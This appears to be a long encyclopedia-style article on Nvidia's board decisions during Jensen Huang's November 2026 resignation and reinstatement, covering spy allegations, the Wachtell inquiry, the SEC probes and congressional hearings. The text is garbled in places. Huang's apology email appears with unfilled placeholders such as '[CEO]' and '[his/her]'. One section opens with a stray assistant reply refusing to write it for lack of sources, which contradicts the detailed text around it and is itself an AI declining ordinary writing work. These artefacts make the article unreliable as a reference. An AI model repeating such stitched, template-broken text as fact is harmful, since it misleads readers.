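# Nvidia's interim leadership and board decisions during Jensen Huang's absence, November 2026

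## Nvidia's leadership and the allegations of early November 2026

Colette Kress, the chief financial officer of the American chip company Nvidia, became interim chief executive on 12 November 2026 and held the role for eleven days. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, had resigned that day as president, chief executive and director. Newspapers had reported that US officials suspected a woman close to him of working for Chinese intelligence. The board also appointed Harvey C. Jones as its first chair that day. On 23 November, Nvidia announced that the board had voted unanimously to return Huang to all three positions. Jones remained chair.

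The board reinstated Jensen Huang only days after its chair had said it "does not intend" to bring him back, according to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. President Donald Trump had publicly asked for Huang's return the day before the announcement, according to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. Nobody has proved the allegations. Independent directors opened an investigation on 8 November, and Nvidia named the outside lawyers two days later. The lawyers had not finished their work when Huang returned.

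### Huang's position before November

Nvidia designs the processors on which companies train and run most large AI systems. Huang, who is 63, co-founded it in 1993 and had led it since. Nvidia's 2026 proxy statement, the document it sent to shareholders before its annual meeting, listed him as president, chief executive and the only executive on the board, and reported revenue of $215.9 billion for the year to January (Nvidia, 2026).

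It put his holding at 870,604,104 shares, or 3.58% of the company, as of 23 March 2026. Huang and his wife hold most of these through family trusts. They have no financial interest in the roughly 58.7 million shares that belong to their charitable foundation, and without those the stake is about 3.3%. Huang owns more Nvidia stock than any other individual, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026), but the investment firms BlackRock and Vanguard Capital Management each hold more than 7%.

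Unlike some founders, Huang did not control his company through his shares. Shareholders must together have held 15% of Nvidia's stock for a year to demand a special meeting, and Huang has less than a quarter of that. He does appear to have held 3% for three years, which allows an investor to put candidates for up to a fifth of the board on the company's own ballot, subject to the bylaws' other conditions. The next window for doing so opens in February 2027. In November, Huang's influence came mostly from his standing. At the annual meeting in June, shareholders re-elected all ten nominees, and he received the most votes in favour, about 16.65 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Shareholders Approve Simple Majority Voting Standard and Re-Elect Board*.

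### The board

Nvidia had thirteen directors in June 2025. Two resigned and one died over the following seven months, which left ten. In May 2026 the board created an eleventh seat for Suzanne Nora Johnson, who joined on 13 July.

| Director | Since | Background | Committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tench Coxe | 1993 | Venture capital (Sutter Hill Ventures) | Audit, compensation |
| John O. Dabiri | 2020 | Professor of engineering, Caltech | Compensation, nominating |
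| Jensen Huang | 1993 | President and chief executive of Nvidia | None |
| Dawn Hudson | 2013 | Former marketing chief, National Football League | Compensation (head) |
| Harvey C. Jones | 1993 | Investor, former chief executive of Synopsys | Audit, nominating |
| Melissa B. Lora | 2023 | Former president, Taco Bell International | Audit, nominating |
| Stephen C. Neal | 2019 | Trial lawyer, former chief executive of the law firm Cooley | Nominating (head) |
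| Suzanne Nora Johnson | July 2026 | Former vice chairman, Goldman Sachs | Audit (expected) |
| A. Brooke Seawell | 1997 | Venture capital (New Enterprise Associates) | Audit (head) |
| Aarti Shah | 2020 | Former information chief, Eli Lilly | Audit, compensation |
| Mark A. Stevens | 2008 | Investor, also a director from 1993 to 2006 | Compensation, nominating |

The audit committee oversaw the accounts and information security, and the compensation committee set executives' pay. The nominating and corporate governance committee had the widest responsibilities. It proposed new directors, handled complaints about breaches of the code of conduct and oversaw trade compliance, including export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The board created a separate committee for export controls only on 17 November, and Nvidia announced it that day. The company also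 had no chief compliance officer.

The Nasdaq stock exchange defines an independent director as a board member who is not an executive and has no relationship that would interfere with independent judgement. The board itself decides who meets this definition, and in the spring of 2026 it found that everyone except Huang did. The test covers business, employment and family ties, but directors who pass it can still be close to Huang or the company. Jones and Coxe had sat on the board with Huang since the year he co-founded Nvidia, and the board counted Shah as independent although her son works there. None of this suggests that these directors acted improperly in November, but "independent" here means only that the board found they met Nasdaq's test.

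Nvidia had never had a chair, which the board said was to give every director an equal voice. Instead, the independent directors chose a lead director from among themselves each year, and in 2026 that was Neal. The lead director could call meetings of the independent directors, presided when the chief executive was absent and spoke for the independent directors to the chief executive on sensitive matters. Neal had also helped clients through internal and government investigations as a lawyer. The company's policies allowed the board to appoint a chair at any time, and on 12 November it chose Jones rather than Neal.

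### What a board may do about a chief executive

Nvidia is a Delaware corporation. Under Delaware law, shareholders elect the directors and the directors appoint the executives, so a board can dismiss a chief executive without shareholder approval. Short of dismissal, it can order an inquiry, cut the executive's pay, impose leave or negotiate a resignation. Nvidia's directors may hire their own lawyers at the company's expense without management's consent.

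However, directors cannot vote a fellow director off the board. Only shareholders or, in rare cases, a court can remove one. If the board had dismissed Huang as chief executive, he could have kept his seat and continued to attend its meetings. He avoided this problem by resigning from the board as well. A board can usually fill an empty seat itself until the next annual meeting, so Huang could become a director again on 23 November without a shareholder vote.

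Kress became interim chief executive, to serve until the board made a permanent appointment. Nvidia said she would also remain chief financial officer.

A listed company must also tell investors when a director or chief executive joins or leaves. It does so on Form 8-K, a short report on major events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The form is generally due within four business days of the event. When the director Ellen Ochoa resigned on 31 July 2025, for example, Nvidia (2025) signed its form on 5 August. The company attributed her resignation to personal reasons and stated that she had no disagreement with it. Such a form records the date and formal terms of a departure but may explain very little about the causes.

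### The allegations

The New York Times first reported the allegations on 29 October, and Esposito (2026) summarised its account the same day in *Trump’s Billionaire Pal Targeted in Mystery Woman Spy Plot*. According to that account, US officials had put a Chinese businesswoman under surveillance because they suspected her of smuggling Nvidia chips to China. She was then a senior figure at Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that bought Nvidia's chips. The officials concluded that she was an intelligence asset who passed commercial information to Beijing, and that she had targeted Huang to get chips into China.

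The newspaper also had evidence that anyone could check. Photographs posted on LinkedIn in June 2024 showed Huang and the woman sitting close together in a bar, and Megaspeed began buying from Nvidia two weeks later. Footage from a restaurant in Taipei showed her standing behind him while he talked to reporters. The photographs and footage establish that the two knew each other, but not that she worked for a government. The order of events in June 2024 also does not show that the friendship produced the sales.

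The Financial Times first reported the romantic relationship on Saturday 7 November. The next day The New York Times reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had overseen a highly classified memo in the spring warning senior officials that Huang was close to a Chinese spy. Political Wire's *Rubio Flagged Nvidia CEO’s Ties to Chinese Spy* (2026) quotes that report. Anonymous sources told Axios that the memo had reached Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department administers export controls, and that Rubio told Trump about Huang on the way to China in May. Cameron (2026), in *What did Trump admin know about Nvidia spy claims?*, compared these accounts with Trump's statement on 9 November that he had learned of the matter "not too long ago", which is hard to reconcile with them.

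The public case that the woman was an agent thus rests on surveillance and a classified memo, both known only through officials and press reports. Landymore (2026), in *Jensen Huang Is Trying to Seize Back Control of Nvidia*, wrote that it was unclear whether she was an intelligence asset. He noted that the US government has wrongly accused people of spying for China before, and described Rubio's memo as "reportedly misleading". Authorities in Singapore, who had questioned her in their own inquiry into Megaspeed, said on 12 November that they had found too little evidence of a crime. However, they suspected her of giving inaccurate information and barred her from returning.

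When officials first briefed Trump, about a year before the story broke, they believed that Huang did not know of any link to Beijing. By late October some senior White House officials had come to doubt this, according to The New York Times, but nobody in government had formally warned him. Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo said the company was confident that the government would tell it about anyone who threatened American industry, and that customers such as Megaspeed received nothing relevant to national security.

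The suspicion mattered commercially because Huang had long lobbied for looser export controls, and in January he had won Trump's approval to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Culper Research, a short seller, had raised his closeness to the businesswoman in May. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so Culper had an interest in alarming investors, but it did not conclude that the relationship was critical to his views on export policy.

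### The denials and Huang's message

China rejected the story from the start. On 30 October, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "groundless speculation" and an attempt to smear the country, according to an Agence France-Presse report in Deccan Chronicle, *China Rejects Claims of Spying on Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). He repeated the denial on 9 November, according to Xinhua's *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026). Three days later, Beijing accused Washington of using false spying claims as a pretext for a technological "blockade", according to The New Indian Express' *China says US using spy claims to justify technology 'blockade'* (2026). None of these statements addressed the details about Megaspeed or the photographs.

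In an email to employees on 8 November, which the company published as *A Message to Our Company*, [CEO] apologised for being unfaithful to [his/her] spouse and for falling short of [his/her] responsibility to colleagues, directors and shareholders. [CEO] wrote that [he/she] supported the board's investigation into the national security concerns and would cooperate fully.

Huang named no one in the email and did not address whether the woman was a spy. His first known answer came through Trump, who told reporters on 9 November that Huang had told him he had "absolutely no idea" of it. Huang has since disputed that she is a Chinese asset, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026). The board initially supported him. In a statement that Nvidia published on 8 November, four days before he resigned, the directors wrote that they had confidence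 in Huang and no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets.

### Dates

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October | The New York Times reports US suspicions about the businesswoman | Esposito |
| 30 October | China denies the report | Deccan Chronicle |
| 5 November | House Foreign Affairs Committee asks to interview Huang | Inquisitr |
| 7 November | Financial Times reports the relationship | Inquisitr |
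| 8 November | The New York Times reports the Rubio memo | Political Wire |
| 8 November | Board opens an investigation | Nvidia |
| 8 November | Huang apologises to staff | Nvidia |
| 9 November | Trump says the FBI is looking into the matter | Cameron |
| 10 November | Independent directors name outside counsel | Nvidia |
| 12 November | Huang resigns, Kress becomes interim chief executive and Jones chair | Nvidia |
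| 16 November | Trump says Huang's return "isn't a bad idea" | Landymore |
| 17 November | Nvidia publishes quarterly results, as scheduled | Nvidia |
| 17 November | Board creates the export control committee | Nvidia |
| Days before 23 November | Chair says the board does not intend to bring Huang back | Nolan |
| 22 November | Trump calls for Huang's reinstatement | Orton |
| 23 November | Board reinstates Huang | Nvidia |
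| 3 December | Huang testifies at a Senate hearing | PBS News |

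## The board's investigation into the foreign intelligence allegations

Nvidia's board announced its investigation on Sunday 8 November, ten days after The New York Times first reported the allegations. In a statement, the directors wrote that a committee of independent directors would oversee the inquiry with help from outside lawyers. They cited recent reports that Huang had been "the target of a foreign intelligence effort". They promised to examine all available information and provide updates "as appropriate". They also wrote that they had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets, and that they had confidence in Huang and his leadership team.

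The word "target" suggested a fairly narrow inquiry. Spies can target a person who has done nothing wrong, so the inquiry could focus mainly on what the spies wanted and whether they got it. It could leave out whether Huang broke Nvidia's code of conduct, whether he should have told the board about the relationship, and whether the relationship affected sales to Megaspeed, where the woman worked. The directors did not say whether they would cover those matters. CNBC reported that the lawyers would look at possible harm to company secrets and national security, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Retains Wachtell Lipton for Jensen Huang Inquiry* (2026).

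On 10 November the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. Nvidia announced this in a single sentence, without giving a scope or timetable. Kim had led the federal prosecutors' office in Manhattan as acting US attorney for the Southern District of New York, after serving as its second-in-command under Preet Bharara. He had joined Wachtell from a rival firm only in October, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Wachtell, Nvidia's pick for Huang probe, built reputation in boardroom battles* (2026).

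Wachtell is best known for advising on mergers and defending boards against hostile takeovers, but it also runs investigations. The National Basketball Association hired it to look into alleged workplace misconduct at the Phoenix Suns after a 2021 news report. In a 2010 memo, its founding partner Martin Lipton warned boards that an inquiry can outgrow its purpose, and advised against costly, open-ended inquiries that make a crisis worse. The firm may therefore prefer a tightly defined inquiry, though the memo was sixteen years old by November and Kim was a prosecutor before joining the firm.

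### How a board investigation works

A board usually starts an investigation of this kind with a resolution that names the members of a committee, sets out the questions it will investigate and lets it hire its own lawyers. The directors therefore set the scope, though lawyers often help draft it and can ask the committee to widen it if they find something unexpected.

The lawyers first tell employees to keep all relevant records. Technicians then copy emails, chat messages, calendars and phones, and the lawyers search them before interviewing anyone. They tend to interview assistants, sales staff and security staff early and the subject of the inquiry last, when they have documents to ask him about. At Nvidia, the useful records would probably include Huang's messages and travel history, the company's files on Megaspeed and any internal warnings about the woman or her employer.

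Private lawyers cannot issue subpoenas. Nvidia can require its own employees to answer questions and can dismiss those who refuse, but Kim could not compel the businesswoman or Megaspeed to talk to him. Nor could he demand the surveillance records or the classified memo on which the case against her reportedly rests. He may therefore be able to find out what Huang told her and what Nvidia sold to her employer, but not whether she worked for Chinese intelligence. The government could share what it knows, though probably only with people who hold security clearances.

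Legal privilege determines how much of this work outsiders can see. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers during an internal investigation. A related rule protects notes and analysis that lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts. A sales contract or text message does not become secret because a lawyer has read it, and an employee who told Kim about a meeting would still have to answer a prosecutor's questions about that meeting.

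The privilege belongs to the client, not to the employees whom the lawyers interview. Lawyers normally explain this before an interview and add that the client may later pass the answers to the authorities. Here the client is the committee or the independent directors as a group, not Huang. That became important when he rejoined the board, because directors normally have a right to see the legal advice that their company receives. Delaware's Court of Chancery recognised an exception in *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), which allows a board to openly form a special committee that can keep its lawyers' advice from the other directors. Nvidia's committee could probably rely on this to keep its work from Huang.

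The client also decides whether to publish the findings. A listed company must disclose some consequences, such as a chief executive's departure, but no general rule requires it to release an investigator's report. The NBA published Wachtell's report on the Suns in 2022, about ten months after the firm began investigating. Nvidia has more reason for caution, because a shareholder sued it on 10 November for allegedly misleading investors about Huang's relationship. Publishing the report could waive privilege and give the plaintiff evidence. Most federal courts also hold that a company that gives privileged material to the government can no longer withhold it from private plaintiffs.

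### What Nvidia disclosed

Nvidia made public very little about how its own investigation would run. The table combines its statements of 8, 10 and 23 November.

| Matter | What Nvidia disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee made up only of independent directors | Its members and its head |
| Lawyers | Joon H. Kim and Wachtell | Their terms of engagement |
| Scope | "All available information" on the reported targeting of Huang | The committee's written mandate |
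| Timing | The inquiry "will proceed to conclusion" | Any deadline |
| Findings | Updates "as appropriate" | Whether it will publish them |

The most important omission is probably the names of the committee's members. *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, before Wachtell was hired, people familiar with the inquiry told the Financial Times that Stephen Neal, the lead independent director, would probably head it. Nvidia did not confirm this in any of the three statements. It also did not say whether Harvey Jones, who became chair on 12 November, was a member, as *Nvidia board dismissed national security risks before investigating Jensen Huang* (YAC News, 2026) pointed out the following day.

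Nvidia's statements differ slightly on who hired the lawyers. On 10 November the company said "the independent members" of the board had hired them, and on 23 November it said the committee had. This may be loose drafting. But if all the independent directors are Kim's clients, those outside the committee can also read his work. If his only client is the committee, the rest of the board may have voted on Huang's return without knowing what the lawyers had found so far.

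### How independent the investigation is

Critics most often objected that the directors had vouched for Huang and played down any harm two days before they named a lawyer to investigate. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, raised this in a letter to Neal, which the committee quoted in a press release on 14 November (*Moolenaar*, 2026). He commended the board for opening an investigation but was "troubled" that its announcement "appears to pre-conclude the investigation's outcome".

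The board's sentence is defensible as a report of what the directors knew that Sunday, with the stock market opening the next morning. They did not rule out a compromise, and they promised to examine the evidence. But the sentence gave them a stake in the result, because if Kim found that secrets had leaked, he would also show that the board had reassured investors before checking. If the directors wanted an open inquiry, they could have announced it without the reassurance or the expression of confidence.

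Moolenaar demanded a "truly open-minded, thorough investigation". He wrote that, if press reports were correct, Huang might have broken several compliance rules, including Nvidia's code of conduct, and that the shareholder lawsuit raised questions about Huang's duties to the company. This would be wider than the inquiry the board described on 8 November. According to the Select Committee on the CCP, Huang resigned hours after Moolenaar sent the letter. In its release, the committee insisted that the board finish the investigation anyway. Nvidia's statement of 23 November did not mention the letter or repeat that the company had no reason to believe anyone had compromised secrets.

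Critics also pointed to how long the directors had worked with Huang. The New York Times counted 161 years of combined service on the board, according to Stanciuc. The directors' start dates give that total for the ten members other than Huang, counting Mark Stevens' first term from 1993 to 2006. Stevens and Tench Coxe joined after their venture capital firms, Sequoia Capital and Sutter Hill Ventures, led a $2 million investment in Nvidia in 1993. Other directors, such as Melissa Lora, had much less history with Huang. A committee of newer directors would address much of this criticism, but outsiders cannot tell whether the board chose one.

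Some directors also had a lot of money at stake. Jones and Brooke Seawell together held Nvidia shares worth $1.86 billion in June, The New York Times reported. Jones alone had about seven million shares, worth roughly $1.5 billion, according to YAC News. Boards usually want directors to own shares because it gives them the same interests as other investors. Here those interests were mixed, because a damaging report could lower the share price at once, while a hidden security problem could cost shareholders more later.

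The reported links to law firms involve Cooley, not Wachtell. YAC News reported that Neal, Cooley's former chief executive, is still senior counsel there, that Cooley incorporated Nvidia in 1993, and that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was a partner at the firm for twenty years. A thorough inquiry would have to cover what Teter's legal department knew about Megaspeed. If Neal leads the committee, he may have to judge the work of a former colleague, and also how well the governance committee, which he heads, oversaw export controls. By hiring Wachtell, the board at least avoided an inquiry by Nvidia's old law firm.

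According to Stanciuc, a spokesman told The New York Times that Huang took no part in choosing the lawyers. But he was still running the company when they were chosen, and three of his relatives worked there. His resignation helped the investigators, because from 12 to 23 November they could question employees who no longer reported to the man under investigation.

### The investigation after Huang's return

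That ended when the board reinstated him. On 23 November Nvidia announced that the committee's investigation "will proceed to conclusion" and that Huang would cooperate with it. The board therefore reinstated him before it had the lawyers' findings. It based the decision on a series of meetings that satisfied it of Huang's candour and on assurances from senior US officials. Nvidia did not say that Kim had given the directors an interim report or advised them on the decision.

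The lawyers now have to investigate a sitting chief executive for the second time in a month. They can again require Huang to cooperate as an employee, but they also have to question people whose careers depend on him. If they find misconduct, directors who have just voted unanimously for his return will decide what to do about it. Jones said in the announcement that the board had "every confidence" in Huang, so the directors have now endorsed him twice while the inquiry was open. The next day, Huamani and Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the vote had drawn attention to the board's independence, in *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO*.

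Three Republican House committee chairmen responded within hours. Moolenaar, Rick Crawford of the intelligence committee and Brian Mast of the foreign affairs committee said the board's "brief internal investigation" and Huang's return did not "erase the national security threats", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Statement on Jensen Huang's Reinstatement at NVIDIA* (2026). The investigation had not finished, though their wording suggests it had.

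No findings appear to have become public by early December. Such investigations can take weeks or months, according to AsiaOne, and can lead to action against executives, changes in governance or more oversight. Nvidia had already made some changes of this kind without waiting for Kim, including creating a committee for export controls and starting a search for a chief compliance officer.

### The SEC's inquiry

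Government investigators have powers that Kim lacks. On 17 November The Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC was conducting a civil inquiry involving Nvidia and might be examining whether the company had misled investors. The newspaper cited people familiar with the matter and did not describe the inquiry's full scope, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Names Interim CEO; WSJ Reports SEC Inquiry* (2026). The SEC declined to comment, as it usually does. It can demand documents and testimony, seek fines and ask a court to bar someone from running a listed company, but it cannot bring criminal charges. Almazora (2026), in *Embattled Nvidia faces SEC probe as California attorney general mulls action*, reported the same day that California's attorney general was also considering a case.

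Four days later, The New York Times reported an SEC inquiry into Nvidia's accounting practices. People briefed on the inquiry said it was at an early stage, according to *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in The New Indian Express. The two newspapers may have been describing parts of the same inquiry, but the difference matters for the board. An inquiry into disclosures could cover what Nvidia told investors about China or Huang, which overlaps with Kim's work, while an accounting inquiry might have little to do with the intelligence allegations.

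Nvidia's next quarterly report, the Form 10-Q, was the natural place to tell investors more, because companies use it to describe risks and legal proceedings. Nvidia had recently been filing the report alongside its results, but on 17 November it promised it only "in the coming weeks", according to Prokerala's *US securities regulator probing Nvidia's investor disclosures* (2026). The company gave no reason and did not link the timing to the SEC. The report was not late, because large companies have 40 days after the end of a quarter to file, which gave Nvidia until 4 December.

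### The House interviews

Huang and Teter had agreed before the reinstatement to give transcribed interviews to the House, and both appeared as planned. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang answered questions behind closed doors for more than eleven hours on 1 December. Teter followed on 2 December. Members of the foreign affairs committee and the select committee on China questioned both men, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

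Teter's interview may be the more useful one for judging the board. A general counsel normally advises directors on export law and would expect to hear about a serious security concern involving the chief executive, so Teter could say what warnings reached the company and whether anyone passed them to the board. Attorney-client privilege could limit the answers, since much of a general counsel's work is legal advice. Congressional committees, however, maintain that they need not honour it, and they usually negotiate over it case by case.

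### The Senate hearing of 3 December

Huang testified in public for the first time since the scandal on 3 December, in a three-hour hearing before the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said the committee would find out "who knew what and when they knew it". He demanded that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter, however marginal they might seem to the company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Kim presumably needs many of the same records.

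Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, asked Huang whether he had misled the board. Huang said he "did not volunteer" his affairs to the directors or to Nvidia, and that the board had not asked him directly until recently, according to Mollman and Feldman. He did not say when. If the directors first asked him after 8 November, they had expressed confidence in him without asking him directly. If they asked shortly before, they had at least heard his answer. Either way, they learned of the relationship late, and apparently not on his initiative. Ricketts replied that he did not believe "a single word" from Huang and called for subpoenas to Nvidia's directors to find out what they knew about his relationships and why he left and came back. Subpoenas could force the directors to disclose what Nvidia has withheld, including who sits on the committee.

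Huang disputed that the woman was a Chinese asset and testified that the US government had never given him a defensive briefing about her, PBS News reported. Officials give such briefings to warn people whom a foreign service may be targeting. The lack of one makes it easier to believe that he suspected nothing, but it does not show whether she was an asset. Huang also apologised for falling short of the standards Nvidia expects of its staff.

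Much of the questioning concerned chips rather than the relationship. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main issue was not "who Mr. Huang slept with" but how he had raised profits at the expense of national security. She accused him of lying to the public and investors. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China. He said the problem arose after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer makers, who build them into systems for data centres and cloud providers.

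Huang testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting or would divert them to China. That leaves open whether Nvidia should have suspected some of its customers. Democratic senator Andy Kim pressed him about companies that rent out computing power, and Huang answered that it was hard to know the end users because "they're not my customers". He described Fleet Intelligence, a technology for checking where chips are, but conceded that some customers and countries might not accept it. He also told Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including some affiliates it had learned about from recent press reports. Nvidia has not said whether this work is part of the board's investigation or a separate one by management.

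After the hearing, Nvidia said Huang had made clear that the company complies with export control laws, according to Mollman and Feldman. A Justice Department official told Newsweek the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. This statement helps Huang and the company, but it was not testimony, and the official did not announce that any investigation had closed. The criminal case over Megaspeed concerns a former customer, so it can continue even if nobody at Nvidia broke the law.

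During the hearing, Trump wrote that the federal investigation into Nvidia should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should carry on with his work if it found nothing important, PBS News reported. The senators expected Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to appear on 17 December, and the committee had authorised a subpoena in case he did not come voluntarily.

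## The resignation of Jensen Huang on 12 November

I can't confirm that Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and I have no sources for the board's decisions or the reasons behind them. If you share company filings or news reports, I can write the paragraph from those.

### Sunday to Tuesday

Huang meant to stay. In his email to staff on Sunday he described himself as "fully committed to NVIDIA", and a company spokesperson said he would go on leading it "without interruption", according to Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang's Nvidia future in limbo amid reported second affair*. He admitted that he had been unfaithful, but not with whom or how often. Anyone who read only the email could have assumed that he meant the businesswoman and nobody else.

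Nvidia had defended Huang before he confessed. After the first New York Times story in October, a spokesperson said that his dealings with the businesswoman were "not unusual or unexpected" and part of his job, according to ABC News' *Nvidia board reportedly preparing to oust CEO Jensen Huang after alleged affairs* (2026). The spokesperson may have believed this, but once the Financial Times had reported a romance, the directors had some reason to ask what else Huang had left out.

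Trump supported Huang in public. On Monday he told reporters that he had phoned Huang "just to see if he's feeling all right", called him "a very honorable man" and predicted that he would "be in good shape". But Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told ABC News on Tuesday that he was prepared to subpoena Huang. Mast gave Huang until Wednesday to answer a request for a closed-door briefing on 18 November.

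Elizabeth Warren had asked Huang to testify before the Senate Banking Committee, and by Wednesday night he had refused. She and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, also asked in a joint statement whether the reported intelligence operation was connected to Nvidia's permission to sell chips to China. Huang was already under heavy political pressure over China before anyone reported a relationship with an employee.

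### Wednesday 11 November

The New York Times based its new story on five people who had worked at Nvidia. Two of them said that someone had filmed Huang and the executive being affectionate at a San Jose hotel in March, during the company's developer conference. Three people briefed on the episode said that Huang's security guards had isolated the bystander who filmed it and offered that person a nondisclosure agreement. The newspaper had not seen the footage. Hanson writes that when its reporters phoned Huang, he objected to their contacting him directly and ended the call. Neither Reuters nor ABC News could verify the story that day.

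A relationship with a subordinate causes problems that a relationship with a customer's employee does not. A chief executive influences the pay and promotion of the people who report to him, so colleagues may suspect favouritism, and the company may face a harassment claim if the relationship ends badly. If Nvidia paid for the guards, the directors also had to ask whether Huang had used company resources to keep the matter quiet. Inquisitr's *Nvidia board considers removing CEO Jensen Huang, Financial Times reports* (2026) says that Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told CNBC that the report made it "much tougher for the board to leave him in position".

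A few hours later The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the board was preparing to oust Huang and could meet that day, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Nvidia board preparing to oust CEO Jensen Huang after extramarital affairs* (2026). A separate source told Reuters that the directors were meeting on Wednesday, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia board reportedly preparing to oust Jensen Huang after second affair report* (2026). The Financial Times reported that they met late in the evening to consider removing him. Nvidia has not disclosed who attended, whether Huang took part or whether the lawyers advised the directors.

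Shortly after midnight in California, there was still no word of a decision by Nvidia's board, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang's fate hangs on Nvidia's board after overnight meeting*. The New York Times later reported that Trump had urged Huang to stay before the board accepted his resignation. The newspaper cited two people briefed on the call, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Accepted Huang's Resignation* (2026).

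Bloomberg described Huang as having given up after weeks of denying the allegations of infidelity and fighting for his job. By the end he looked "broken and shattered" and had started using phrases like "whatever", according to the version in The Straits Times' *Whatever. I don’t care* (2026).

Reuters reported a relationship with a second employee on Thursday, citing two people familiar with the matter. It did not describe her job, so it is unclear whether she worked under Huang directly. The story came out after the board had accepted his resignation, according to Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang Reportedly Had Third Affair; Nvidia Exit Caps Week of Scandal*. It cannot have influenced the decision unless the directors had heard about the relationship privately.

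Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's best-known criticism also came too late to affect the outcome. On 13 November he accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of failing to keep Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China (PBS News, *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips*, 2026). Two days later he said that if Nvidia were a bank, "a lot of the executives would be removed" (Ma, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says if Nvidia was a bank*, 2026). US banking regulators can remove a bank's executives for serious misconduct, but no regulator has a similar power over a chip company, so the decision about Huang belonged to the board.

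### The date and terms of departure

Huang's resignation took effect on 11 November, and Nvidia announced it on 12 November. The effective date comes from the company's Form 8-K, filed at 8:52 a.m. New York time on Thursday, according to secwatch.observer's *Jensen Huang resigns as NVIDIA CEO; CFO Colette Kress named interim CEO* (2026). Hanson and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026) also takes the date from the filing.

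The confusion comes from Nvidia's own statements. In its press release on Thursday, the company wrote that Huang had resigned "effective immediately", and Jones later gave the date as 12 November. The Form 8-K is more reliable because securities law requires the company to include the date of the event. Nvidia had until 17 November to file the form but filed it within hours, before the stock market opened, probably because newspapers had already reported that the board was discussing his removal.

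Nvidia has not announced any severance payment, special treatment of Huang's shares or non-compete agreement. The summary of the filing on secwatch.observer mentions none either, but it is five lines long and was written by a language model, so the omission is weak evidence that there were none.

Other facts make a large payment unlikely. Nvidia has for years said in its proxy statements that its executives are at-will employees without severance agreements, so Huang probably had no contractual right to severance. He kept the shares he already owned, and *Forbes* put his fortune at more than $150 billion. Executives who resign usually lose unvested stock awards unless the board decides otherwise. A ban on joining a competitor would have been hard to enforce because California voids most such agreements.

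### The explanations of 12 and 17 November

Nvidia gave no reason for Huang's resignation in its release of 12 November. It thanked him for his "immeasurable contributions to the company and the industry" and did not mention the relationships, the businesswoman or the investigation. This was legal, because a company normally has to explain a director's resignation only if it results from a disagreement about how the company operates, and Nvidia reported none in the release.

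Jones gave a reason for the resignation on 17 November, at the start of a call with analysts about the quarterly results. He said that Huang had "voluntarily resigned" after "disclosure of personal behavior" that was inconsistent with Nvidia's "code of conduct, standards, and cultural norms". He added that the board had accepted the resignation unanimously and that he would take no questions about the circumstances (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nvidia chair closes the door on Jensen Huang comeback*).

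The two accounts are compatible, but the second is much less flattering to Huang. By then he was trying to come back, having written on X earlier that day that he "would be honored" to return, and Jones used the call to rule that out. If the board had only thanked Huang, it would have struggled to explain why it did not want him back. This gave Jones a motive to mention the misconduct, though not to invent it, since Huang had admitted to part of it.

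Jones did not say who had disclosed the behaviour or to whom. The phrase could mean that Huang told the directors about it, or that they read about it in The New York Times. Huang's Senate testimony in December makes it unlikely that he volunteered this, but he may have told the directors when they asked. In that case, they would either have learned of the relationship with the executive between Sunday and Wednesday, or have already known of it when they expressed confidence in him. The second possibility would be considerably worse for the board.

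### The code of conduct

Nasdaq requires every listed company to publish a code of conduct that applies to directors, executives and other employees. The code must cover conflicts of interest and provide for enforcement. Only the board can exempt a director or executive from the code, and the company must promptly tell investors about any exemption.

Large companies commonly treat a romance between a manager and a subordinate as a conflict of interest. Some forbid it, while others require the manager to report it so that the company can move one of the two to a different department. A transfer hardly works when the manager is the chief executive, to whom everyone ultimately reports. Disclosure would still matter, because the directors could then have someone else decide the subordinate's pay.

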